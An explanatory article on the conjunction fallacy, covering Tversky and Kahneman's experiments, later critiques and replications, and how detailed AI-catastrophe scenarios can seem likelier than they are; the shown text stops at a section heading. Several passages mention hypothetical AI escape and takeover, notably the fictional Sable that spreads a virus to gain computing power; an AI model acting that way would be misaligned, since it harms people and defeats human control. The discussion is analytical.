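# Conjunction effects and why detailed catastrophe scenarios seem likelier than they are

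## Why is a detailed story less probable than a vague one?

A conjunction effect occurs when people judge an event combined with a fitting detail to be more probable than the event alone, although adding a detail can never make it more probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman established the effect in the 1970s and early 1980s. Their most famous question is about a fictional woman named Linda, whom most people think is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The effect matters to anyone who forecasts by telling stories, as people often do when they argue about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

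Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, describe a survey of 245 students at the University of British Columbia. Half of the students estimated the probability that a massive flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. The other half estimated the probability that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people that year. The average answer (a geometric mean) was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake with the flood. The added detail made the forecast more convincing even though it made it less probable, since any year that contains the second event also contains the first, and such a flood could have other causes.

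### Counting the possible futures

An outcome is an event, such as "a flood kills a thousand people" or "AI causes a catastrophe", however it comes about. A scenario is an outcome together with a particular sequence of events leading to it. The students' estimates were higher for a scenario than for its outcome. This violates the conjunction rule, under which "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone or B alone.

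A detailed story is less probable than a vague one because fewer possible outcomes fit it. In a made-up example, there are 10,000 equally likely versions of the year 1983. A great Californian earthquake occurs in 100 of them, and 20 of those 100 also have a deadly flood. Another 50 have a deadly flood from some other cause, such as a hurricane. The probability of a deadly flood is then 70 in 10,000, or 0.7%, while the probability of an earthquake and a flood is 0.2%. No choice of figures can reverse that order, because every version with both events includes a flood. This is true whether or not the two events are related. Adding a detail makes a story less probable unless the detail was certain to hold anyway.

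In the same 10,000 years, 20 of the 100 earthquake years have a flood, so the probability of a flood given an earthquake is 20%. This conditional probability, written P(flood given earthquake), is far larger than the other two probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that it causes much of the error. People naturally ask how likely an effect is once its cause has occurred, and the high answer raises their estimate of the probability that both occur.

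If a reporter announces that the earthquake has struck, a listener should raise the probability of the flood from 0.7% to 20%. But a forecaster who writes the earthquake into a scenario adds another claim that could be false, without any evidence that the earthquake has happened.

For longer stories the same bookkeeping gives the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

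Each factor is the probability of the next event given that everything before it has happened. Using the plain P(B) and P(C) instead would be correct only if the events were independent, and events in a decent story usually depend on one another.

### A 10% outcome inside a 0.16% story

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability that AI causes a catastrophe by 2050 at 10%. She then writes a story about it and adds six details. An American company built the system. The company meant it for AI research. It copied itself onto rented servers, it used an engineered virus, a rival government had just refused a pause in development, and the first person to notice anything worked at a bank. Let each detail be 50% likely, given the catastrophe and all the details before it. The whole story then has a probability of

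0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0016

or about 0.16%. In terms of counting, take 6,400 equally likely futures. Catastrophe happens in 640. An American company built the system in 320 of those, and the later details cut the number to 160, 80, 40, 20 and finally 10.

The other 630 catastrophic futures still count toward the forecaster's 10%. In 320 of them, somebody other than an American company built the system. In another 160, an American company built it for some purpose other than research, and the remaining details account for the rest. Together with the 10 futures in which every detail holds, they make up the original 640, or 10%. An Alignment Forum entry on *burdensome details* explains the principle: a theorist needs enough evidence to pin down every detail she adds, but she can sum over the details on which she makes no claim. So a critic who correctly calculates the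 0.16% has learned how unlikely the detailed story is, but nothing yet about the 10%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, recommends in his essay *Burdensome Details* (2007) that people feel each detail as a weight and add the weights up. He measures the weights in bits, and each bit halves the probability. The six details above add up to six bits, which lowers the probability by a factor of 64. He also warns against treating evidence for one part of a story as evidence for the whole story. Good evidence that companies use AI to do AI research would support the second detail in the forecaster's story but would not make the engineered virus any more likely.

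The story feels quite different when it is told forwards. Suppose all six details hold in 11 of the 6,400 futures, and 10 of those 11 end in catastrophe. A reader who has accepted the details will find the ending about 91% likely, which is correct given those details. But the details and the catastrophe occur together in only 10 of the 6,400 futures, or about 0.16%, and the chain rule gives that result whether one starts from the details or from the catastrophe. A reader who takes 91% as the probability of the whole story overrates it more than five-hundredfold.

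The conjunction rule also means that a reader who gives the whole story a 5% chance must give the outcome at least 5%, since every future in which the story comes true includes a catastrophe. If he had put catastrophe at 1% the day before, he has to change one of the two numbers, but the rule doesn't determine which. The story may have shown him a route he had never considered, in which case 1% was too low, or the good writing may have swayed him, in which case 5% is much too high. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can help in the first way, by stimulating the imagination, establishing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on its probability, but they object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate that probability.

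### Many routes to one outcome

An outcome that can happen in several ways is a disjunction (A or B or C). Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, treats human extinction as a disjunction because any of several dangers could cause it, including one nobody has foreseen. He adds that disjunctions make for an "awkward and unpoetic-sounding prophecy", which may be part of why futurists prefer a single story.

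*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, sorts the ways AI could turn out very badly into four families: catastrophic misuse by people, AI systems that escape human control, a few people seizing power, and a geopolitical shift towards authoritarian states. Barak adds a catch-all, the "hot mess", in which many factors combine and nobody can point to a single cause. He guesses that if things go badly, it will be in this way, so a forecaster who examined only the first four would miss the one he thinks most likely.

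His families overlap, so one can't simply add up their probabilities. For two routes the formula is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

where the last term removes the futures that the first two have counted twice. Give each of five routes 3%, again as an illustration. If no two can happen together, the total is 15%. If they are independent of one another it is about 14%, and if they always happen together it is only 3%. Somebody who shows that one route is impossible has therefore removed at most 3 points, and somebody who lists five routes has not shown that the total is large. Ten routes at one in a million each come to one in a hundred thousand at most.

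People misjudge both structures. *Judgment under Uncertainty*, a 1974 survey article by Tversky and Kahneman, reports an experiment in which the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose between bets on drawing marbles from a bag. One bet paid out if a player drew a red marble from a bag that was half red, a probability of 0.50. Another paid out if the player drew red seven times in a row, replacing the marble each time, from a bag that was 90% red, a probability of 0.48. A third paid out if the player drew red at least once in seven tries, again replacing the marble each time, from a bag that was 10% red, a probability of 0.52. Most people preferred the second bet to the first and the first to the third, so in both comparisons they chose the bet they were less likely to win.

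Because the three probabilities are so close together, the choices show the direction of the error better than its size. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the probability of a single step, 90% or 10%, and adjust too little for all seven steps. They expected this bias to make people too optimistic about plans, where every step has to succeed, and too relaxed about complex systems such as nuclear reactors, which can fail if any essential part does. Applied to AI, the bias would lead people to overestimate the probability of one long catastrophe scenario and underestimate the probability of catastrophe by any route.

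Detailed stories can also reassure. Yudkowsky describes arguments that a technology is safe because of five separate conditions, all of which must hold for humanity to survive. Such an argument sounds thorough, but each extra condition makes it weaker.

### Overrating a story without breaking the rule

The conjunction rule compares a story only with a part of itself, so it can't rank two different stories, and the longer one may well be more probable. Barak compares two well-known accounts of an AI takeover. "AI 2027", a forecast in story form that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, follows a series of ever more capable systems through companies and government offices. The other is the story of Sable, a fictional AI that escapes and spreads a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power. Barak finds "AI 2027" much more realistic because it relies less on a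 sudden jump in capability and more on a chain of systems inside plausible institutions. Finding a particular step in one story hard to believe is a good reason to prefer another story, even one with more steps.

A person who sees both descriptions and still breaks the rule by judging "A and B" more probable than A commits the conjunction fallacy. When the violation appears only between separate groups, as with the flood, psychologists call it a conjunction error. People can also badly overrate a scenario without breaking the rule. Suppose a reader gives the forecaster's six-detail story a probability of 5% and catastrophe in general 12%. Those numbers are in the right order, but if each detail is a coin flip, the story's probability should be 12% divided by 64, or about 0.19%. The reader has overrated it by a factor of about 27.

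His two answers don't reveal the mistake. To catch it, someone would have to ask him for the conditional probability of each detail and multiply them, or read him the other 63 versions of the story, each with one or more details reversed. If he found each of those as plausible as the first and also gave it 5%, his total for catastrophe would be 320%. Hardly anyone is tested this way outside a laboratory. Tversky and Kahneman point out that even a sophisticated judge can't easily make sure that no narrower version of an event would seem more probable to him than the event itself. Earlier studies that compared people's estimates with the product of the separate probabilities had found that people generally overestimate conjunctions. Tversky and Kahneman therefore treated judging a conjunction more probable than one of its parts as an extreme symptom of this tendency, which may be considerably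 more common.

### The quarrel over AI

Sceptics of AI catastrophe ask how it would happen. People who believe the risk is real often answer with a story, and the dispute then shifts to the story. The Sable story comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that this story takes up one of the book's three parts, and that the book uses parables throughout where it should make testable claims. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that "AI 2027" is vivid fiction with no causal mechanism for its ever more powerful systems. He multiplies the chances of its critical steps and gets a probability close to zero.

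Proponents reply that a low probability for one story barely changes how likely the outcome is. Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making an event look improbable by listing many required steps and multiplying their probabilities without accounting enough for how the steps depend on one another. Each side thinks the other is bad at probability, and both cite the same psychologists. Marcus was reminded of the Linda problem when he read "AI 2027". Yudkowsky had used the same problem in a 2008 chapter, where he argued that vivid scenarios mislead people and that people underestimate dangers that can come about in many ways.

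## What did Tversky and Kahneman find?

*Judgments Of and By Representativeness* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes their first test of the conjunction rule, which they ran in Jerusalem in 1974. They gave 184 people four short personality sketches. Each sketch suited one label and clashed with another. For example, a man might sound like a cab driver but not like a member of the Labor party. Half of the people ranked the probability of labels on a list that included these two separately. The other half ranked a list that included only the combination, a cab driver who belongs to the Labor party. On average, the second group ranked the combination as more probable than the first group ranked the clashing label alone.

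Some participants ranked the same labels by how well the man represented each group, and their ranking was almost identical to the ranking by probability, with a correlation of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect match). Tversky and Kahneman use the term "representativeness" for how well a description fits one's picture of a person, process or situation. They think people use it when asked for a probability.

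That usually works, because common things tend to be typical. But adding a detail can improve the fit while shrinking the class. A blue square looks more like a blue circle than like a circle, even though every blue circle is a circle. People can tell fit from frequency when a question requires it. In a later check, 68% of a group of Stanford students said it was more representative of a female Stanford student to weigh between 124 and 125 pounds than to weigh more than 135. In another group, 78% said that more of these women weighed over 135 pounds than between 124 and 125.

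### Linda and Bill

For the English version of the experiment, Tversky and Kahneman invented a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, and as a student she cared about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Readers ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. These included that she is a bank teller, that she is active in the feminist movement, and that she is both. The other five gave her other jobs and interests, such as selling insurance, or working in a bookstore and taking yoga classes.

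A companion problem is about Bill, who is 34, intelligent, unimaginative, compulsive and "generally lifeless". At school he was good at mathematics and weak in the humanities. The key statements are that Bill is an accountant, that he plays jazz for a hobby, and that he is an accountant who plays jazz for a hobby.

Each person saw one of the two problems with all eight statements, including the combination and both of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman call this a direct test. The table gives the share of people who ranked the combination above its less fitting part (the bank teller or the jazz player).

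| Group | Bill | Linda |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates with no training in statistics | 92% | 89% |
| Graduate and medical students with some statistics | 86% | 90% |
| Doctoral students in decision science with advanced courses | 83% | 85% |

The overall rate was 88%. Statistical training made no reliable difference here, although it helped in some simpler versions that showed only the two critical statements.

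Each participant also saw the other problem in an indirect form, which listed either the combination or its two parts. The two forms gave nearly the same results, although Tversky and Kahneman had expected people to make errors in the indirect form, where nobody could compare the critical statements, and to catch the error in the direct form. Among the untrained undergraduates, the feminist bank teller had an average rank of 3.3 relative to the five other statements, and the bank teller had 4.4, in both forms. People seem to have judged each statement separately by how well it suited Linda.

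A separate group of 88 students ranked the statements by resemblance. The average ranks for resemblance and probability had a correlation of 0.96 for Bill and 0.98 for Linda. Those figures compare group averages over a short list, so we can't tell from them whether any particular person judged by resemblance. Linda's interests are evidence about what she does now, so the agreement isn't a mistake in itself. It is a mistake only where the two rankings should differ, as when one statement includes another and so can't be more probable than it, however well it fits the description.

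Extra detail doesn't by itself make a description seem more probable. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the personality sketch and called Linda only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked her being a feminist bank teller as less probable than her being a feminist or her being a bank teller. The added detail also has to be compatible with the rest of the description. People thought Bill was likely to be bored by music, but they judged "Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" less probable than either half.

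A preregistered replication by Leung, Wong and colleagues, with 1,032 participants in separate groups, again found the effect for Linda. It probably did not find the effect for James, the other invented person in the study, so a personality sketch doesn't guarantee it.

### What physicians did

Students guessing about strangers might lack the knowledge to judge well, so Tversky and Kahneman gave medical cases to 103 internists in the Boston area, 37 of whom were taking a postgraduate course at Harvard. One case was a 55-year-old woman with a blood clot in the lung ten days after gallbladder surgery. The physicians ranked six conditions by how likely she was to experience them, and the instructions reminded them that she could have more than one. Shortness of breath is typical for such a patient, and partial paralysis is very unusual. One item on the list was partial paralysis, and another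 was shortness of breath together with partial paralysis.

Across five cases of this type, between 73% and 100% of the physicians ranked the pair of symptoms as more probable than the unusual symptom alone, with an average of 91%. Another 32 physicians, at Stanford, ranked the symptoms by how representative they were of the patient's condition. Their rankings correlated above 0.95 with the probability rankings in every case.

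Medical knowledge may not protect people from the conjunction error because they use that knowledge to judge how well symptoms fit a disease. Someone has to know about lung clots to recognize that breathlessness fits one and paralysis doesn't. When Tversky and Kahneman confronted another 24 physicians with their own answers, the physicians did not defend them, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

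Later studies also found that doctors make this error, but their findings are less consistent about its cause. In *Assessment of cognitive biases and biostatistics knowledge of medical residents*, 68.6% of the residents broke the rule on a clinical problem. Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022), in *Analysis of Physicians’ Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, used a task closer to a scenario, because one event has to follow another. They asked obstetricians about a baby coming brow first. For a successful vaginal delivery, the baby has to turn to a better position, and the mother then has to deliver from that position. Lung specialists estimated the probability that a biopsy would reveal cancer, which requires that the patient has cancer and that the biopsy detects it.

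Of the 215 physicians, 78.1% gave the whole sequence a probability too high to be consistent with their own estimates for its steps. This test was somewhat stricter than the one in 1983, because it usually also counted it as an error when a physician gave the sequence the same probability as one of its steps. The size of the errors is more informative than how many physicians made them. The lung specialists' estimates for the sequence averaged 19.8 percentage points above the product of their two estimates for the steps, and the gap for the first group of obstetricians was 12.8 points. A second group of obstetricians did no better, even though they estimated the steps first, which should have made the arithmetic easy.

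Arkes and colleagues doubt that representativeness explains this, because neither step was an unusual event that needed a typical one beside it to seem believable. They conclude that the physicians did not know the multiplication rule or did not recognise when to use it. Only one of the 215 gave the exact product of the two steps' probabilities. So people can overestimate the probability of a sequence of events even when it doesn't make an especially good story.

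### Details that fit and details that explain

In Linda's case, the added detail that she is a feminist makes the statement more convincing because it fits the sketch of her personality. Feminism has nothing to do with working in a bank, and if anything the two stereotypes clash slightly. Tversky and Kahneman distinguish this from cases where the added detail offers a cause or motive for the event, whether or not it fits any background.

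Their simplest example of a causal detail is about Mr. F., a man picked at random from a health survey of adult men of all ages in British Columbia. They asked 115 students which was more probable: that Mr. F. has had one or more heart attacks, or that he has had one or more heart attacks and is over 55. The question included no personality sketch and put the two statements right next to each other, but 58% still chose the second.

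Tversky and Kahneman suspected that students made this error because age and heart attacks are linked. To test this, they had another 90 students compare "Mr. F. has had one or more heart attacks" with a statement that Mr. F. has had one or more heart attacks and that Mr. G., an unrelated man from the same survey, is over 55. The details were as common as before, but Mr. G.'s age could not help explain Mr. F.'s heart attacks. The error rate fell to 29%.

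That experiment leaves the answers of 29% of the students unexplained. Some of them may have averaged. A person who thinks that 10% of the men have had heart attacks and 30% are over 55 might estimate that about 20% fit both descriptions, which breaks the conjunction rule even without a causal story. Tversky and Kahneman accept that averaging may explain some errors, but they don't think it can explain all of them, because an average can't be higher than both of the numbers that went into it.

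Their evidence came from a question about a runner named Peter, whose best time for the mile was 4:06. Of 96 Stanford students, 48% thought it more probable that he would run the second half-mile under 1:55 and finish under 4 minutes than that he would do either one. This result has not held up well. Ludwin-Peery (2020), in *Limited Domain Structure for Conjunction Errors*, asked 100 online participants and 100 students to give the probabilities as percentages, and both groups on average gave the combination a lower probability than the single event, as they should. But the argument against averaging also has support from the study by Arkes and colleagues, in which 19 of the 84 lung specialists gave the successful biopsy a higher probability than either of its two steps.

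Adding a motive can make an event seem more likely, just as adding a physical cause can. Tversky and Kahneman described John P. to 171 students as a meek, somewhat secretive owner of an import-export company who had a conviction for smuggling and was under police investigation. The students ranked possible conclusions of the investigation. One group's list included the statement that Mr. P. killed one of his employees, and the other group's version added that he did it "to prevent him from talking to the police".

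Mr. P. could have killed the man for other reasons, such as revenge or self-defence, so adding the motive makes the statement less probable. But students ranked the killing as more likely when they saw the motive, with an average rank of 2.90 out of four instead of 3.17. Half of the students who saw the motive thought Mr. P. was more likely to have killed the man than to be a drug addict, compared with 23% of those who saw no motive. From this and similar problems, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that a motive tends to have this effect if it explains the act reasonably well, seems fairly likely on its own, and would not have come to mind anyway.

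### Forecasting 1983

Tversky and Kahneman also found conjunction effects in forecasts. In October 1980, they asked 93 people to suppose that the tennis player Björn Borg, who had just won his fifth Wimbledon title in a row, would reach the 1981 final. Most of them (72%) thought he was more likely to lose the first set and win the match than to lose the first set. Winning fitted their picture of Borg, so adding it made the lost set easier to believe. The same people ranked political events for 1981, and 68% thought Ronald Reagan was more likely to support unwed mothers and cut federal support to local governments than to support unwed mothers.

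An earlier experiment by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein used a sequence of events involving Tom W., a character who resembles an engineer and not a journalist. People thought Tom was less likely to choose journalism as his college major than to choose journalism, quickly become unhappy and switch to engineering. The switch makes the story fit Tom's character better. Tversky and Kahneman see a weakness in this example because "Tom will choose journalism" normally suggests that he sticks with it.

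The studies closest to real forecasting avoided that problem by showing each person only one version. The first, in April 1982, was the students' survey about the flood and the Californian earthquake. In July, Tversky and Kahneman repeated the design with 115 participants at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts from industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work.

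One group of these forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that both a Russian invasion of Poland and this suspension would happen. An invasion would be an obvious reason for the suspension. Another pair of questions covered a 30% drop in American oil consumption, either alone or together with a dramatic increase in oil prices.

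| Event in 1983 | Judges | Outcome alone | With the added event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people (added: Californian earthquake causes it) | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations (added: Russian invasion of Poland) | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30% (added: dramatic price increase) | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

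In every row, the longer description has the higher estimate. The professionals did no better than the students. Their estimate for the scenario with the invasion was more than three times their estimate for the diplomatic break alone, the largest relative difference in the table.

All of these figures are geometric means: the *n*th root of the product of all *n* people's answers. If three forecasters answer 0.01%, 0.1% and 10%, their ordinary average is about 3.4%, nearly all of which comes from one person. Their geometric mean is about 0.2%. The geometric mean is the more sensible summary when answers differ by factors of ten or a hundred.

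The exact ratios are a little fragile. People answered by choosing one of nine values: "less than .01%", 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 25% and "50% or more". Moving one person from 0.1% to 0.01% changes a geometric mean as much as moving that person from 10% to 1%, so averages as low as 0.14% depend a good deal on how many forecasters chose the lowest value. The finding that the scenario scored higher is more reliable. For the flood and for Poland, Tversky and Kahneman used a test based only on the order of the answers. If the wording made no difference, a gap as large as either of these would appear less than once in a hundred tries.

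The two versions went to different people, so these are conjunction errors, and no forecaster in Istanbul contradicted himself. Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* (2007) that the people who judged the diplomatic break alone can't have taken the question to mean a break without an invasion, because they had never seen the version that mentioned one.

The factor of about three is also only the minimum correction that would make the Polish estimates consistent. The two probabilities would be equal only if an invasion of Poland were the only possible reason for the two governments to break off relations. If the forecasters thought that half of the probability of a break came from other causes, a 0.47% chance of the invasion and the break would require a 0.94% chance of a break in general, almost seven times the 0.14% that the other group gave.

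### How a cause raises the estimate

Tversky and Kahneman trace the high estimates for the scenarios to the conditional probability of the effect given its cause. If the Soviet Union invaded Poland, for example, Washington and Moscow might well break off relations. Tversky and Kahneman think the high conditional estimate acts as an anchor, a starting value that pulls the final answer towards it. They don't think people deliberately answer the conditional question instead of the one they were asked.

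They checked this with a question about heart attacks. When asked for percentages, 65% of 147 students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. The students who made this error gave an average estimate of 45% for the combined group. Other students estimated what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, and averaged 59%. If the students who made the error had simply answered that conditional question, the two averages should have been about the same. The lower figure fits the idea that the conditional estimate pulled their answers towards it, though it would also fit a mixture in which some students answered the conditional question outright and others did something else.

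In the forecasts, the people who saw only the outcome may instead have guessed too low. A careful forecaster in 1982 might have put the chance of an invasion of Poland at 1% and the chance of a diplomatic break after an invasion at 47%. Multiplying them gives 0.47%, exactly the average estimate for the scenario. Her answer would be sound, and the mistake would be the other group's, who put a break at 0.14%, perhaps because they never thought of Poland.

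Tversky and Kahneman come close to this reading. They describe the earthquake as a reminder that a devastating flood could happen that way. They also guess that the effect was smaller for oil because anyone who imagines a huge drop in consumption will think of a price rise without help. Their rule that motives work best when they are not obvious also fits this reading. A detail can apparently raise an estimate by making a story convincing or by making people aware of a route they had missed, and the forecasting studies can't separate the two effects. If the same experiment had included a group that estimated the probability of the invasion and the probability of a break given the invasion, it would have been easier to tell which of the two estimates was wrong.

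It is easier to see how added detail can mislead when the detail is a guess about a past event. In one example, the claim that a defendant left the scene of a crime may seem more plausible with a motive added, such as fear of being accused of murder. A lawyer who fills in such motives can strengthen a case by making it more coherent, but Tversky and Kahneman note that "a good story is often less probable than a less satisfactory one."

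People can also make this mistake because examples of a narrow class are sometimes easier to think of than examples of the wider class that contains it. Students estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would find in four pages of a novel, and their median answer was 13.4. Other students estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, which include all of the "ing" words, and their median answer was 4.7. Tversky and Kahneman call the ease with which examples come to mind "availability". It could also make a detailed scenario seem likelier, since a flood caused by an earthquake is easier to picture than floods in general.

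### From one sentence to a whole scenario

Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, and they say the results don't show how common such errors are. The 88% rate comes from two personality sketches in which they made the less probable description fit the person better. It is not an estimate of how many people will overrate a given forecast. The rate also fell, sometimes greatly, when they reworded the questions, offered bets or asked about numbers of people instead of percentages.

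It is also uncertain how well findings from the Linda problem apply to forecasts. Ludwin-Peery found that the Bill and heart-attack problems still produced errors, with people rating the combination about 5 to 10 percentage points too high on average. But the people who made large errors on one type of problem mostly didn't make them on another. In a larger study with 200 students, errors on three health problems had correlations of 0.45 to 0.71 with each other, but only 0.08 to 0.13 with errors on the Linda problem. If a single weakness caused all of these errors, we would expect the correlations with Linda to be higher.

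Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults’ and children’s decision-making*, found more of a connection. Their participants judged descriptions of people, and also games in which a single player had to draw a chip of the right colour while both members of a rival team had to do so. In all three studies, adults who made more errors about people also made more errors about chips. The same was true of 10- and 11-year-olds but not of younger children, which would make sense if people have to learn what is typical before it can mislead them. Getting adults to think aloud, though, reduced their errors about people but not about chips. A shared habit probably contributes to both kinds of error, along with other causes that vary from task to task. Because the causes vary, the flood, Poland and oil studies are better evidence about scenarios than the Linda problem is.

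Those studies have limits. The average estimates were all between 0.14% and 3.1%, and few people have much practice estimating probabilities that small. An increase from 0.14% to 0.47% is only a third of a percentage point, and it doesn't show that a good story would also triple an estimate of 10% or 20%. Participants also had to give a number straight away, without discussing the problem or looking anything up.

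The scenarios were also only one sentence long, and each added one event to another. Tversky and Kahneman expected the effect to extend to much longer stories, because further details may keep improving a scenario's fit and so make it seem likelier. They believed this was a main reason why detailed scenarios appeal to politicians, futurologists and everyone else. That is a reasonable guess, but their forecasting experiments tested only one added event. They did not test whether a tenth detail raises a scenario's apparent likelihood as much as the first, or whether by then readers have started to find details they don't believe.

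## Is the conjunction fallacy a real error of judgment?

People who rank Linda as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller have made a mistake only if they understood the question as Tversky and Kahneman meant it. Critics have suggested that they may have heard "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist", or taken "probable" to mean plausible or believable. They may also have taken "and" to include everyone who is either a bank teller or a feminist, just as a host who invites "friends and colleagues" invites both groups. Under any of these readings, their answer can be sensible.

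The critics are partly right. Clearer wording greatly lowers the error rate, so the 88% error rate in the original study overstates how many people are confused about probability. But many people still make the error when the wording leaves little room for another reading.

### A bank teller who isn't a feminist

In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) trace the misreadings to a rule of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice described. Listeners assume that what a speaker tells them is relevant. The sketch of Linda is logically irrelevant to the comparison, because any woman is at least as likely to be a bank teller as a feminist bank teller. A cooperative reader therefore looks for a version of the question in which the sketch matters, and an obvious one is whether Linda is a feminist bank teller or a non-feminist one.

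Tversky and Kahneman had worried about this too. When they showed 142 students only the two critical statements, 85% chose the feminist bank teller, but choosing between the two may lead readers to contrast them. So they asked another 119 students to rate the probability of each statement from 1 to 9, which makes sense even if one statement includes the other. The feminist bank teller averaged 5.6 and the bank teller 3.5, and 82% of them rated the feminist bank teller higher.

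They then reworded the general statement to describe Linda as a bank teller "whether or not" she was an active feminist. Of 75 students, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller higher, and only 16% rated her lower. Misreading could explain the drop from 82% to 57%, but the mere mention of feminism also seems to have made the bank teller sound more like Linda, which would have narrowed the gap even if nobody had misread anything. Separate groups gave the plain bank teller an average rating of 3.3, the "whether or not" version 3.9 and the feminist bank teller 4.5, although the first two statements mean the same thing.

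Hertwig and Gigerenzer review other psychologists' rewordings of the problem, which produced widely varying results. Macdonald and Gilhooly wrote that Linda "may or may not" be active in the feminist movement and asked what would be true of her in ten years, and the error rate fell from 75% to 21%. Morier and Borgida added "Linda is a bank teller who is not a feminist" to the list, which should have stopped people from reading "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist. The error rate barely changed for Linda (80% to 77%) but fell from 77% to 49% for Bill.

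Dulany and Hilton asked 61 people what they had understood. Of the 32 who judged the conjunction more likely, 16 had read the bank teller statement as intended. On that count, 26% of the whole group made a real error, and about as many gave the same answer because they had misread the statement.

The misreading is harder to find in other problems. Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 of their physicians whether they had taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only one, and 60 said they had not. For the tennis question, they gave 56 students imaginary set-by-set results for Borg's final. Nearly all accepted that Borg "will lose the first set" whether he went on to win or lose the match.

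### What people mean by "probable"

Hertwig and Gigerenzer focus more on the word "probable", which has many meanings in everyday English and German besides the mathematical one. They gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the conjunction rule. The students then explained the word "probability" to an imaginary person who didn't know it. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who had broken the rule gave no mathematical ones.

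The students gave these paraphrases after answering, so some may have been describing their answer instead of how they first understood the question. The answer is still an error under the most common paraphrase, "possibility". If it is possible for Linda to be a feminist bank teller, it is at least as possible for her to be a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman note that the conjunction rule also holds in the mathematical theory of possibility.

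The second most common paraphrase, "correspondence" between Linda and her activities, would justify the answer. But a person who judges by that correspondence is doing roughly what Tversky and Kahneman call judging by representativeness. The two camps would then disagree mainly about whether the person or the question is at fault. This makes little difference for a forecast. A reader who calls a scenario "quite probable" because it is coherent may be giving a reasonable answer, but anyone who records that answer as a probability will be misled.

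People may also prefer detailed statements because such statements are more useful. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, a forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% may be more useful than a forecast of 3% to 12%, even though it is more likely to be wrong. They accept that this preference could make the conjunction rule harder to notice, but they don't think it explains the error, because people also make the error when they choose bets.

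In one of these tests, 60 students could imagine winning $10 by betting on a statement about Linda, and 56% bet on the feminist bank teller. Another test avoided the words "probable" and "and" altogether. It used a die with four green faces and two red ones, which would be rolled 20 times. Students chose a sequence and won $25 if it appeared on successive rolls. The two main options were:

- red, green, red, red, red
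- green, red, green, red, red, red

The second sequence is the first with an extra green at the start, so it can win only if the first also wins. But it looks more typical of a die with mostly green faces. About half of the 260 students played for real money. Of those, 65% chose the second sequence, compared with 62% of the rest.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer cite Macdonald's suggestion that even in this test, students may have thought they were betting on the number of greens and reds in any order. The longer sequence would then be the better bet, since the probability of two greens in six rolls is 8.2%, compared with 4.1% for one green in five rolls.

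When Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 other students an argument for betting on each sequence, 76% picked the correct argument. In a similar test about Linda, 65% of 58 students preferred the argument that she resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. People seem to find the conjunction rule more convincing when they think about winning and losing bets. One student, after accepting the rule, explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

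Statistical training helps when the comparison is easy to see. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on the 1-to-9 rating scale, compared with 82% of the undergraduates. With the original list of eight statements, advanced courses had made no difference.

### Asking how many

Small changes to the health-survey problem can greatly affect how many people make the error. In the version with numerical answers, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate how many men had had a heart attack and how many were over 55 and had had one. They varied whether students answered in percentages or in numbers of men out of 100, and whether students first estimated how many of the men were over 55. The table gives the share of students who made the error.

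| Form of answer | Without estimating men over 55 | After estimating men over 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage of men | 65% | 31% |
| Number out of 100 men | 25% | 11% |

Tversky and Kahneman think counting helps because people picture a group of men and notice that one group contains the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer think it helps because "how many" has only one meaning. When they asked students how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, feminists or both, none of 20 broke the rule in one study and 3 of 23 did in another.

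To test the two explanations, they kept the 200 women but asked for the probability that one of them, picked at random, was a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. The error rate was 67%, compared with 16% when they asked "how many" without giving the size of the group. These results favour their explanation, at least for Linda. But part of the usual advantage of counting comes from asking for estimates, whereas the standard Linda problem asks for a ranking. People break the conjunction rule about 30 percentage points less often when they estimate than when they rank.

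Hertwig and Gigerenzer also reduced errors without asking students to count. They first asked how typical Linda was of each group, so the sketch of her had already served a purpose when they asked about probability. The error rate fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who were thinking aloud.

### Kahneman and Hertwig test it together

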